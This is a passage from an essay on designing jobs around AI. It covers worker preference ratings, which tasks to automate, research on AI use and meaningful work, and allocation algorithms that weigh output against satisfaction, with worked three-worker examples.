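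In *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (2024), an essay for Britain's Institute for the Future of Work, the philosopher Charlotte Unruh argues that a system that predicts what workers want and adjusts their tasks removes their ability to choose, even when its predictions are accurate. A firm could partly meet this objection by letting workers see and correct their inferred preferences before the software uses them.

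### Putting two people's ratings on one scale

Suppose Ana rates judging damage 5, phone calls 4 and checking forms 3, and Ben rates them 3, 2 and 1. Ana's mean is 4 and Ben's is 2. Subtracting each person's mean, a common way to normalise ratings, gives both of them +1, 0 and −1, so the software treats the two workers as identical.

Subtracting the mean is right if Ben just rates more strictly than Ana. But he may really dislike his work, and the subtraction discards the only evidence of that. If 3 means neutral, Ana dislikes none of her tasks and Ben likes none of his.

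How much normalising matters depends on the allocation rule. If Ana and Ben each do a fixed number of tasks and the software maximises total satisfaction, normalising changes nothing, because it lowers the total for every possible allocation by the same amount. If the number of tasks each person does can vary, the raw scores favour giving every task to Ana, who rates each one two points higher, and normalising prevents this. But if the rule is to help whoever is worst off, the software would give Ben the judging if it used raw scores, and would have no reason to prefer him if it used normalised ones.

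The firm can keep both pieces of information by storing each person's mean rating separately. To find out what that mean reflects, it can have everyone rate the same description of an imaginary job. If Ben also rates that job two points lower than Ana does, he is probably a strict rater. The firm could also get a common unit by asking workers how much extra pay would make up for a task, though this has its own difficulties.

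### When people have reason to misreport

Once ratings affect assignments, workers have a reason to exaggerate. Normalising stops them from gaining by raising all their ratings, but they can still gain by widening the gaps between ratings. If Ana rates the tasks 5, 1 and 1 instead of 5, 4 and 3, her mean drops to 2.33. Subtracting it gives judging damage a score of +2.67, well above Ben's honest +1.

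A fixed budget of points limits how much workers can exaggerate, because putting more points on one preference leaves fewer for the others. Unruh worked on a prototype at the Technical University of Munich in which workers divided points between categories, such as travel, to show which preferences mattered most. Workers could still misstate their preferences, for instance by putting no points on something they were sure to get anyway. Some procedures that use only rankings make honesty a worker's best strategy.

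Workers may also hide their dislike of a task. A worker who checks forms has good reason to call the task vital if calling it pointless could lead the firm to automate it and her job with it. The survey that Ranjit and colleagues used included a statement about worrying that giving up a task could reduce one's influence or visibility. A firm is more likely to get honest answers if it first commits to what will happen to people whose tasks are automated.

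### Changing tastes, and what enjoyment leaves out

Lee and colleagues found that people's preferences can change even while they are describing them. Preferences can also go out of date, and Unruh borrows the phrase "fossilised preference models" for systems that rely on old answers. A handler who has never judged damage can only guess whether she would like the task, and in her first week she will mostly be rating how hard it is. The firm could let people try a task for a few weeks before rating it, date each answer, and ask again after any change to the work. Lee and colleagues also recommend repeating the exercise.

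The firm must also decide what to ask about. A worker may enjoy checking forms because it is quiet, without finding it meaningful or learning anything from it. If the software maximises enjoyment, it will keep giving her forms, and after a year she will be no better at judging damage. Asking whether she enjoys each task, finds it worthwhile and is learning from it would reveal the conflict in three short questions. The firm could then guarantee everyone some time on tasks that build skills, regardless of enjoyment scores.

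### When the data work against the people who gave them

Workers who tell their employer that they enjoy their work can end up with more of it. In *Managers Allocate Additional Tasks to Intrinsically Motivated Employees*, Sangah Bae, a management researcher at Northeastern University, and a co-author found that managers gave extra tasks to the employees who seemed to enjoy their work most. The managers assumed these employees would enjoy the extra tasks too and so be less likely to burn out.

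*The downside of managers relying too heavily on 'intrinsically motivated' workers* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes research involving more than 4,300 people. When managers with two staff had to assign chores such as filing, only 55% chose the one they thought enjoyed the work more. The preference was much stronger in a laboratory study of 100 people in groups of three, where each manager had to interrupt one of two employees competing for a $5 bonus. In that study, 74% of managers interrupted the more motivated employee, and only about 30% of the motivated employees won the bonus. Managers expected extra work to reduce such employees' satisfaction by 0.2 points, but the employees reported a one-point drop.

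Software that maximises raw enjoyment scores would treat Ana the same way, and could do so all day. Bae and her co-author suggest keeping a running tally of who has received extra tasks. Allocation software can do this easily, and can also use the tally to limit how many each person gets. The firm can also keep individual ratings out of appraisals and redundancy decisions, and show managers only group averages. Data protection law may already require some of this, but the claims office would need to promise it before asking workers to rate anything, because Ana can't withdraw a rating of 5 once her manager has seen it.

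## Dividing tasks between people and machines

Ratings of each task show which work people would like to keep, but the firm still has to decide what the machine will do. It could automate whatever the machine does better or at lower cost and leave people the rest. It could follow comparative advantage and give the machine the tasks where its lead over people is largest. It could ask workers which tasks they want to be rid of, or it could automate some cases from start to finish and leave the others entirely to people. The same job can consist of very different tasks depending on which rule the firm uses.

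### A 40-hour job

A hypothetical adviser works 40 hours a week, ten on each of four tasks. The adviser rates their enjoyment of drafting reports at 8 out of 10, client meetings at 7, checking at 3 and data entry at 2, an average of 5.

Suppose the firm buys software that drafts the reports, and the adviser spends the ten hours this frees checking them. The week now has ten hours of meetings, ten of data entry and twenty of checking, and the average falls to 3.75. If the software does the data entry instead and the adviser sees more clients, the average rises to 6.25. The first arrangement may not save the firm anything, because all the time saved on writing goes into checking.

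The choice of what to automate and the choice of how to fill the time give four possible weeks:

| Software takes over | Free time goes to checking | Free time goes to meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Data entry | 5.25 | 6.25 |

The change in average enjoyment is the share of the week reassigned, here a quarter, multiplied by the difference in enjoyment between the new task and the old one. Automating data entry leaves the average 1.5 points higher than automating drafting, and filling the freed time with meetings leaves it 1 point higher than filling it with checking. If the firm automates drafting, the adviser's average falls below the original 5 even when meetings fill the time.

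The firm might cut a job instead of filling the freed time. With four such advisers, the software frees 40 hours a week, or one full-time job. If the firm cuts that job and shares the remaining work equally, the other three advisers average 4 when the software takes over the drafting, or 6 when it takes over the data entry. The average of 6 looks like a success only because it leaves out the adviser who lost the job.

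The twentieth hour of meetings is probably less enjoyable than the first, though these sums treat them as equal. But enjoyment of meetings would have to fall from 7 to 4.5 across all 20 hours for the 6.25 week to be no better than the original. A more serious problem is that clients may not want ten more hours of meetings.

### Giving the machine what it does best

The simplest rule is to give each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. Engineers have long used a version known as the Fitts list, after the American psychologist Paul Fitts, which sets out what people do well and what machines do well. The rule is reasonable for a firm that cares only about output, as long as the firm has enough machine time for everything the machine does better.

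When machine time is limited, it is better to divide tasks by comparative advantage. Suppose the claims office has a fixed budget for an AI service that can check 60 forms or write 10 letters in an hour. A handler can check six forms or write two letters in that time. The AI is ten times as fast at forms but only five times as fast at letters. If the office moves an hour of the AI's time from letters to forms, it gains 60 checked forms and loses 10 letters. Handlers then spend five hours writing those letters instead of checking 30 forms, so the office ends up with 30 more checked forms and the same number of letters.

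Handlers who like writing letters are lucky in this example, because the same reasoning would have left them with the forms if the AI's lead had been larger on letters. The rule also protects people less as machine time gets cheaper. Once the office can buy as many machine hours as it wants for less than handlers cost, it can't justify keeping either task for them on grounds of output. Handlers are then left with work that the machine does badly, that customers want a person to do, or that the law requires a person to do.

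### What is left for people

The classic objection to automating everything the machine does better comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge studied operators in automated process plants and also drew examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who see operators as unreliable try to remove them, but then leave them whatever tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. The job becomes an "arbitrary collection of tasks", mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

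People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the firm installed the machine because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is also poorly placed to judge which of its decisions are wrong.

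Taking over from a machine is harder than watching it, because skills fade when people stop using them. An experienced operator who has spent a year watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Faults also tend to call for unusual actions, which require more skill than normal running. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants depended on operators who had learned the process by hand, and that their successors would never be able to learn it that way. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, a cost that a simple comparison of people and machines leaves out.

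Bainbridge also thought that operators without enough skill to take over had one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible". In a single anecdote from the paper, managers at an automated plant had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process back to manual. The paper also cites a preliminary Dutch-led study in which operators felt a greater sense of achievement when they had a controllable process and a rich pattern of activities, but those results are correlations.

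Checking an AI's work differs somewhat from watching a dial, because the checker has to read each form and errors may be common enough to keep her alert. If the claims software misreads one form in ten, the woman who checks 42 forms a day will find about four errors. If it misreads one in a thousand, she will go almost five working weeks between errors. As the software improves, her job gets closer to the one Bainbridge described. The firm could send her just the forms that the software flags as uncertain and a small sample of the rest, and give her other work for most of the day.

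Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift so that they keep their skills. Similarly, an office could leave some claims for handlers to judge without the software. This would slightly reduce daily output, but staff would be able to tell when the software is wrong.

### Skilled and tedious supervision

Overseeing machines can also be a good job. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked at more than twenty companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. Where these companies had adopted generative AI, professional and technical workers increasingly oversaw and analysed a process they used to carry out themselves.

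The study compares work with generative AI to older jobs supervising automated systems. People widely regard operating complex systems in nuclear power or aerospace as interesting and well-paid work, though intense. Industrial machine operators who oversee automated equipment are often paid less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill. Generative AI seems to be producing a similar range. Some workers do tedious reviews of what the AI has written, while others interpret information and track down problems, which takes more skill and holds their attention better.

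The difference seems to be what the person can do about what they see. An adviser who checks that software has copied the right figures into a report can only pass it or send it back. An adviser who notices that the figures make no sense for this client, finds out why and changes the advice uses most of an adviser's knowledge. A list of tasks might call both "review", so the invented adviser's score of 3 for checking may be right for the first kind and much too low for the second.

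*Humans in the Loop* recommends interfaces that let people see what the system is doing, jobs that let them learn and move on to other roles, and training in judgment and in the subject. It also finds that employees often have considerable freedom in how they use the tools. Case studies of twenty-odd companies can show that both kinds of job exist, but not which is more common.

Firms in the study often used generative AI to clear "bottlenecks", where growing numbers of simple tasks keep people from more valuable work. Automating those tasks could give workers the 6.25 week, provided they enjoy the more valuable work.

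### Whether AI reaches the enjoyable tasks

Many people expect machines to take the dull work anyway, in which case a firm could follow the simplest rule and improve jobs by accident. The survey of 171 tasks by Ranjit and colleagues was partly a test of this. Its 33 statements about meaning covered five dimensions:

- **Pointlessness:** whether the task seems pointless or serves only bureaucracy.
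- **Value:** whether it matters to the organisation, allows freedom and gives a sense of accomplishment.
- **Status:** whether the worker keeps doing it to look competent, busy or important.
- **Human abilities:** whether it needs empathy, personal presence, moral judgment, creativity or leadership.
- **Flourishing:** whether it supports happiness, health, purpose, values, relationships and financial security.

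The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. They told the model to answer as a person in the relevant job and rate every statement. They used a patent-based index to identify exposed tasks, meaning those that current or near-term AI could plausibly do or speed up substantially, whether or not any firm has automated them. They compared 3,179 exposed computer tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, allowing for differences between occupations and sectors.

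Seven of the 33 statements showed a clear difference between exposed and less exposed tasks. On a five-point scale, exposed tasks scored 0.29 points higher for needing new ideas, 0.13 higher for making the worker feel happy and 0.11 higher for freedom in how to do the task. They scored 0.23 points lower for in-person contact, 0.21 lower for responding to other people's emotions, 0.15 lower for building relationships and 0.11 lower for feeling socially supported. Exposed tasks included an art director's first layout and an actuary's probability tables. Counselling students was among the less exposed tasks.

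The largest difference, on new ideas, is the least certain. When the researchers used only the workers' own ratings of the 171 tasks, six of the seven results stayed in the same direction, but this one did not. The researchers suggest that the workers underestimated how novel their tasks were, but people who do a job every week can probably rate a task's novelty more accurately than a language model given a one-line description of it.

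The model's ratings differed from workers' by 1.10 points on average, only slightly more than workers' ratings differed from each other. Adding the model as an extra rater raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.63 to 0.74, but adding a version with its answers shuffled between tasks produced nearly three quarters of that increase. The model had therefore learned something about individual tasks, but less than the full increase suggests.

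The differences in happiness and freedom are also small beside the typical one-point disagreement between two people who know the same task, so they can't help decide whether to automate a particular report or form. The list of seven doesn't include statements that a task is satisfying, or meaningful and worthwhile. Ranjit and colleagues warn of "mass demoralization", but a difference of a tenth of a point is too small to support that warning. Their results do undermine the expectation that AI will mostly take over work people dislike.

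They also suggest that the work left over may involve more contact with other people. The shift workers' disagreement about serving customers shows that some workers would welcome this and others would not. A firm that automates the computer tasks and leaves all its handlers with phone calls will please some and drive others away.

A separate part of the study asked 197 software developers what kind of AI they would design for the same tasks. Workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical, while developers leaned towards polite, strict and imaginative ones. The difference in preferred strictness was largest in social services and education, where work often involves exceptions. A teacher loses some autonomy if software rejects late coursework, even if it handles only the paperwork.

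### Automating what workers want rid of

The firm could also start by asking workers which tasks they want automated. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. They asked workers to rate from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do it completely. Before answering, workers had to think about whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared losing their job.

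The average answer was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less. When people were at least moderately in favour of automation, they said in 69% of cases that it would free their time for more valuable work. They cited repetitiveness in 47% of these cases and stress in 26%.

Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was only −0.28, so enjoyment accounts for about 8% of the variation in how tasks rank on desire for automation. People may want help with a task they enjoy because there is too much of it, or keep one they dislike because they don't trust anyone else to do it. A firm that has asked only about enjoyment should therefore ask about automation separately. Desire for automation also depends on occupation. In arts, design and media, only 17% of tasks had an average rating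 above the midpoint, and several participants wanted AI for project management or research but not for creating anything.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how well existing systems could do each task, and sorted the tasks into four zones. Tasks that workers want to hand over and AI can do get a green light. Tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep get a red light, which the researchers treat as a reason for caution rather than a ban. Tasks that workers want to hand over but AI can't yet do are research opportunities, and the rest are low priority.

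This is a practical way to sort the tasks in a job, but the experts were judging AI as it was in early 2025. As the systems improve, research opportunities become green lights and low-priority tasks become red lights. AI's limits then rule out fewer tasks, and the firm has to rely more on what workers want.

The two surveys suggest that what AI can do has little to do with what workers would like it to do. Ranjit and colleagues found that workers felt slightly happier and freer when doing tasks exposed to AI, while Shao and colleagues found that workers were slightly more likely to want to hand over tasks that AI could do, with a correlation of 0.17. These findings seem to conflict, but both relationships are weak, and one study measured exposure with patents while the other used experts' ratings. A firm that wants automation to improve jobs therefore has to choose which tasks to automate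 with that aim.

Following workers' wishes has its own problems, partly because people can misjudge what they would miss. An adviser may find ten hours of data entry dull, but it may also be the only part of the working week that doesn't require concentrating hard or being agreeable to clients. A task that one worker wants to lose can also be another worker's whole job. For example, seven handlers might vote to automate the form checking that an eighth does all day.

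A task can also be partly automated. The survey included a five-level scale of human involvement, from an AI that works alone to one that needs a person throughout. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common preference in 47 of the 104 occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. If firms adopt the experts' minimum, they can expect some workers to resist.

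### Keeping whole pieces of work together

The remaining rule divides the work by case rather than by step. In the claims office, the software processes simple claims from start to finish, and handlers do the same for harder ones. Because handlers complete whole claims, they keep the task identity that Hackman and Oldham considered important.

Dividing work by step can increase output. A harder claim takes an hour, including half an hour to judge the damage. If software could judge the damage and a handler needed ten minutes to check its answer, the claim would take 40 minutes of staff time, and the office could close 84 a day instead of 56. Handlers would no longer judge damage themselves. They would spend half the day on the phone and the other half checking forms or the software's judgments.

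To close 84 claims a day without breaking them up, the office would need software that could settle 28 of them alone, or one in three. In practice the software would need to settle more, because it would take the easier claims. If the claims left for handlers took 70 minutes each, the handlers would close only 48 a day and the software would have to settle the other 36, or 43%. A firm can test whether software can do this on old claims before buying it. As AI gets better at finishing cases alone, the loss of output from keeping cases whole should shrink.

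This way of dividing the work is also hard on handlers. If the software takes every easy claim, they face difficult ones all day, and new handlers have nothing simple to learn on. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators, whose hard tasks can become harder when automation removes the easy ones. The office could reserve some easy claims for trainees and for handlers who have just finished a distressing case, such as an hour with a customer whose house burned down.

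### Copying, approving and drafting first

A person assigned a task may still use AI to do it, and how they use it changes how the work feels. Yidan Yin, a management researcher at Penn State, and three co-authors tested this in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, 269 participants did writing tasks matched to their occupations. Some wrote without AI, some copied AI-generated text, and some wrote a draft first and then refined it with AI. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

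*Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026), written for Penn State, reports that people who copied AI output felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who wrote by hand. They also found the work nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do it without AI. The losses in meaning and confidence persisted through a second task. People who wrote a draft before using AI scored about the same as those who had no AI.

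In the short run, however, copying raised enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result by as much as 29% compared with writing by hand. But on the second task, people who had copied were 21% less satisfied with the result than those who had written by hand both times. A firm that introduced such a tool and surveyed staff the next day might get good scores for enjoyment while the work was becoming less meaningful to them.

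The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so it can't show what happens over months. The fall in satisfaction may also come from the contrast between an easy task and a harder one. In an office where AI always writes the letters, nobody would go back to writing them themselves, so that fall might never appear. The loss of ownership would matter more there, because it came while people were still using the AI.

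Most jobs mix the two kinds of work, though. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments, with 3,562 participants, on what happens when people move from AI-assisted work to a task they do alone. According to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025), people wrote more engaging posts, longer reports and warmer emails with AI. The improvement did not carry over to the next task, which they did alone, and they sometimes did slightly worse than people who had never used AI. They felt more in control without the AI but less interested. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) reports that intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake, fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%.

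These participants lost interest afterwards even though they had collaborated with AI, whereas drafting first seemed to protect people in the Penn State experiment. The order of work may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different tasks and measures. Automating one task can change how people feel about the next, so the adviser who rated data entry 2 before the firm automated the drafting might rate it 1 afterwards.

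*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of sharing a creative task and measured the output. The 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next day. In one group, the AI produced the ideas, outline, draft and edits, and students could only approve or reject them. In another, students devised the story and its outline, and the AI wrote it. In the third, students worked with the AI throughout.

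Students who could only approve the AI's work were less satisfied with the process than those who supplied the outline or worked with the AI throughout. Some of the approvers wrote that they felt removed from the story and were far from proud of it. Their change in story quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points worse, on a seven-point scale, than that of students who worked with the AI throughout. The 0.27-point gap between the approvers and students who supplied the outline could have been due to chance. Total writing time did not differ significantly between the groups.

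This is about the best result a work designer could hope for, but it comes from students writing fiction with a model that is now several generations old. The approvers were also told not to contribute ideas, which few employers would insist on. A newer model might write a better story alone. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to outlast those in quality, because they think people will still want control over creative work. They also accept that approving may suit routine tasks that nobody finds very satisfying. Data entry is an obvious example.

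The students who supplied the outline did not write the story themselves, but they were about as satisfied as those who worked on every stage. Workers may therefore be able to give up some steps and still feel that the result is theirs, as long as they decide what it should be. For creative and high-autonomy work, Ranjit and colleagues suggest that software ask for the worker's own ideas before offering a draft, and let people mark the parts they want to do themselves.

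Other studies report similar effects in less detail. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on an experiment with 408 people, reports that using AI reduced people's sense of meaning and ownership, but less so among those who were already satisfied with their jobs. A badly designed tool may therefore do the most harm to the least satisfied workers. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) describes a survey of 1,923 adults in Canada and the United States, in which people who relied on AI reported less confidence in their own reasoning, though low confidence could equally have led them to rely on AI.

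The firm in the 40-hour example could use AI to halve drafting time and still leave the reports to the adviser. If the adviser spent the five hours saved each week on client meetings, the average rating would be 4.88, close to the original 5 and well above the 3.75 of the adviser who only checks. Drafting with AI may be less enjoyable than drafting alone, but even if its rating fell from 8 to 5, the average would be 4.5 and the firm would still gain the extra client meetings.

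## Writing satisfaction into the allocation algorithm

Once a firm has decided which tasks stay with people, its software needs a rule for assigning them. Most of these rules leave out satisfaction. *Accommodating Employee Preferences in Algorithmic Worker-Workplace Allocation* (Haid, Stohrer et al., 2022) reviewed 31 papers on matching employees to work. Cutting costs was the most common goal, even though the review had looked especially for papers that tried to satisfy preferences. Adding satisfaction to the rule takes little mathematics, but different ways of doing it can give the same person quite different work.

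### The assignment problem

In the simplest case there are as many workers as tasks, and the firm has an estimate of what each worker would produce on each task. The assignment problem is to give everyone one task so that total output is as large as possible. Let x_ij be 1 if worker i does task j and 0 if not, and let p_ij be what that worker would produce. The software then maximises

total output = sum of p_ij × x_ij over all workers and tasks

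on condition that each worker has exactly one task and each task has exactly one worker. The quantity to maximise is the objective function, and the conditions are constraints.

Most workplaces need a looser version, called the general assignment problem. *Multi-Cycle Assignment Problems with Rotational Diversity* (Spieker, Gotlieb and Mossige, 2018) defines it as a problem in which a worker can hold several tasks up to a limit, a task can take one worker longer than another, and some workers can't do some tasks. Software can't try every possible assignment, because the claims office can give each of its eight handlers seven of the day's 56 claims in more than 10^45 ways. Computers can solve the one-task-each version exactly and quickly without trying every assignment, but nobody knows a method for the general version that is fast in every large case.

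This invented example has three workers, so it is small enough to check by hand. Satisfaction is each worker's rating of the task out of 10.

| | Output on task 1 | Output on task 2 | Output on task 3 | Satisfaction with task 1 | Satisfaction with task 2 | Satisfaction with task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Cem | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

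There are six possible allocations. In the next table, 2-1-3 means Ana does task 2, Ben does task 1 and Cem does task 3.

| Allocation | Output | Total satisfaction | Product of satisfaction | Lowest satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1-3 | 22 | 11 | 48 | 3 (Ana) |
| 1-2-3 | 21 | 19 | 224 | 4 (Cem) |
| 1-3-2 | 21 | 16 | 96 | 2 (Ben) |
| 3-1-2 | 21 | 15 | 120 | 4 (Ben) |
| 2-3-1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 2 (Ben) |
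| 3-2-1 | 19 | 17 | 175 | 5 (Ana and Cem) |

A firm that wants only output would choose 2-1-3. Ana is better than Ben at both tasks 1 and 2, but her lead is larger on task 2, so she has a comparative advantage there. Task 2 is also the task she likes least. If Ana and Ben swap tasks, output falls from 22 to 21 and total satisfaction rises from 11 to 19.

Those two allocations, 2-1-3 and 1-2-3, make up the Pareto frontier for output and total satisfaction. The other four have less satisfaction than 1-2-3 and no more output, so a firm that cares only about these two totals can ignore them.

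### Adding satisfaction to output

The most direct method is a weighted sum:

objective = output + w × total satisfaction

The weight w is how many units of output the firm would give up for one point of satisfaction. Allocation 2-1-3 scores 22 + 11w and 1-2-3 scores 21 + 19w, so they are equal when w is 0.125, and 1-2-3 scores higher when w is above that. To choose between them, the firm only needs to decide whether eight points of satisfaction are worth more than one unit of output. With more workers, the frontier usually has more allocations on it, so the exact value of w matters more.

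A weighted sum can also miss a sensible compromise. Suppose a seventh allocation had an output of 21.5 and satisfaction of 13. It would be on the frontier, because no other allocation beats it on both output and satisfaction, but no value of w would select it. At a weight of 0.125, it scores 23.125 and the other two score 23.375. At any other weight, at least one of them still scores higher.

Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, used a weighted sum to assign workers to production lines for car parts such as doors and hoods. They scored each assignment from 0 to 1 on how much the worker preferred it, how little strain it caused and how much experience the worker had with it, then added a term for spreading preferred work evenly. Their simplest method picks the best-scoring assignment at each step. Its average scores were 0.60 for experience and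 0.43 for preference when the weights favoured experience, 0.42 and 0.60 when they favoured preference, and 0.52 and 0.57 when all three factors had equal weight.

The equal weights kept about four fifths of the possible gain in preference and more than half of the possible gain in experience, which is encouraging if experience is a fair stand-in for output. Ten industry experts gave the worker allocations an average of 8.5 out of 10, but they complained that the software sometimes moved people between lines mid-shift. The study did not measure whether anyone on the lines was more satisfied.

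Nasuta and colleagues first tried to plan the machines and the workers together, but often got no usable plan in a reasonable time, so they settled for scheduling the machines first and the workers second. This is practical, but it means the software fixes what each line will make on each shift before it accounts for workers' preferences.

### Setting a minimum

A firm can instead maximise output while keeping everyone's satisfaction at or above a set minimum. With a minimum of 4, three of the six allocations qualify, and two of them, 1-2-3 and 3-1-2, tie for the highest output at 21. The software could return either, because satisfaction above the minimum doesn't affect its choice. The firm would have to add an instruction to break ties by total satisfaction, which would select 1-2-3.

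With a minimum of 5, the only allocation left is 3-2-1, and output falls to 19. No allocation meets a minimum of 6. A minimum is probably the easiest of these rules to explain to staff, but the firm has to say in advance what happens on days when it can't meet the minimum.

Haid and colleagues did the reverse, making the total of employees' preferences the objective and the firm's requirements, such as qualifications and minimum and maximum hours, the constraints. The method scheduled 100 employees in about a minute, so computing time is unlikely to be a reason for leaving preferences out. The method suits work that any qualified person does about equally well. Where their performance differs a lot, the firm would also need to add a minimum output constraint. Haid and colleagues had not yet tried the system in a real workplace.

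### Multiplying workers' scores

The weighted sum and the total in Haid's system don't depend on who gets the satisfaction. Allocation 1-2-3 gives Ana and Ben their favourite tasks and Cem his least favourite. Multiplying the three scores takes some account of how satisfaction is shared, because one low score pulls the product down. Raising one person's score from 2 to 4 doubles the product, as does raising another's from 4 to 8.

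Economists call this the Nash product. According to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), the mathematician John Nash showed that, for two people, maximizing this product follows from a set of basic assumptions about bargaining. In the example, it again selects 1-2-3, with a product of 8 × 7 × 4 = 224. One way to keep output in the objective is to score each worker by output times satisfaction, which would also select 1-2-3.

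Multiplying the ratings also removes one problem in comparing them across people. If Ana used numbers twice as large as everyone else's, every product would double and the choice would not change. Multiplying does not help when someone rates everything a few points lower. If Cem rated the three tasks 2, 3 and 1 instead of 5, 6 and 4, the product for 1-2-3 would fall to 56 and the product for 3-2-1 to 70, so he would get task 1 instead of task 3. He would gain nothing from this if the ratings were added instead. A firm cannot fix the problem by subtracting each person's mean rating, because that produces zeros and negative numbers, which make the product meaningless.

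*Operational Research* (2023) points out another weakness of the Nash product, which is that a new option can leave some people worse off. For example, if the firm trains Ben for a fourth task, the software might then give Cem a task he likes less.

### Helping the worst-off worker

The last rule maximises the lowest score and selects 3-2-1, where nobody scores below 5. Output is two units lower than under 1-2-3, and total satisfaction is two points lower. Ana drops from 8 to 5 so that Cem can go from 4 to 5, which Ana may not think is fair.

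Allocation 3-2-1 looked wasteful when judged by output and total satisfaction. If the firm measures satisfaction by the lowest score instead, the frontier has four allocations: 2-1-3, with an output of 22 and a lowest score of 3; 1-2-3 and 3-1-2, both with an output of 21 and a lowest score of 4; and 3-2-1, with an output of 19 and a lowest score of 5. So the firm has to choose how to measure satisfaction before it can tell which allocations are wasteful.

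Ties are common under this rule because it depends only on the lowest score. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines a refinement called leximin, which raises the lowest score as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Both 1-2-3 and 3-1-2 have a lowest score of 4, but leximin would rank 1-2-3 higher because its second-lowest score is 7 rather than 5.

The sum, the product and the worst-off rule are points on a scale called alpha fairness. When alpha is 0 the software maximises the sum of the scores, at 1 it maximises the product, and as alpha grows it gets closer to the worst-off rule. For other values of alpha, it maximises the sum of u^(1−alpha)/(1−alpha), where u is each worker's score. In the example, the software chooses 1-2-3 until alpha reaches about 3.25, and 3-2-1 after that. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness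 for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) notes that it is often unclear beforehand which alpha suits an application. A manager would also find it hard to explain to Ana that she lost task 1 because alpha was 3.5 and not 3. *Operational Research* describes rules that help the worst-off until the loss to everyone else passes a set limit, and such a limit is easier to defend.

### Giving Cem a turn

So far, these rules have all treated one day as if it were the whole job. Under both 2-1-3 and 1-2-3, Cem does task 3 every day, because he is the least productive of the three workers at every task and his output suffers least on task 3.

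Suppose the firm uses 1-2-3 on two days of the week and 3-1-2 on the other three. Output is 21 every day. Satisfaction averages 6.2 for Ana and 5.2 for both Ben and Cem. The lowest average is above the 5 that the worst-off rule achieved with a fixed allocation, and the firm produces two more units a day. But Ana and Ben are less satisfied than under that allocation, and total satisfaction falls from 19 a day to 16.6. The calculation also assumes that a good day makes up for a bad one.

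Software can produce this kind of rotation without a fixed rota. Spieker and colleagues count how many rounds have passed since each task last went to each worker, and combine that count with the expected profit. The longer a pairing goes unused, the higher its priority, until the software chooses it. This works even when workers are absent without notice, which would disrupt a fixed rota. In one of their case studies, on assigning software tests, the method rotated the work and lost less than 4% of the original objective. The study had no human workers, so it didn't test whether rotation affects satisfaction.

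Rotation can also be too rigid. Some foster care agencies in the United States give each new case to the caseworker who has waited longest for one. In *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, Highsmith (2026) shows that this keeps caseloads equal but leaves caseworkers much less satisfied than they could be, because they have different preferences about the children's ages, languages and locations. Highsmith's alternative uses those preferences and keeps workloads equal on average.

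Whether output then rises or falls depends on why workers prefer certain cases. Caseworkers who like the cases they handle well will do better work, while those who like the cases that need the least effort may do worse. Highsmith shows that an agency can predict whether output will rise or fall from a one-question preference survey and its existing records. The records allow a fair comparison because strict rotation assigns cases more or less at random. In simulations with about twenty workers, the prediction was right about 90% of the time. Any firm that already rotates its work could run the same check before changing how it assigns work.

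### A model for financial analysts

*Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (Duckworth, Zlatev and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to put workers' interests into an allocation rule for office work. The rule was developed for analysts at a large asset manager, a company that invests other people's money. The company has to publish the value of its funds at the end of each trading day. Before it does, the analysts check possible errors in the data, many of which turn out to be false alarms.

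The model first estimates how long each task would take each analyst:

expected time = average time for that type of task × complexity / analyst's efficiency at that type

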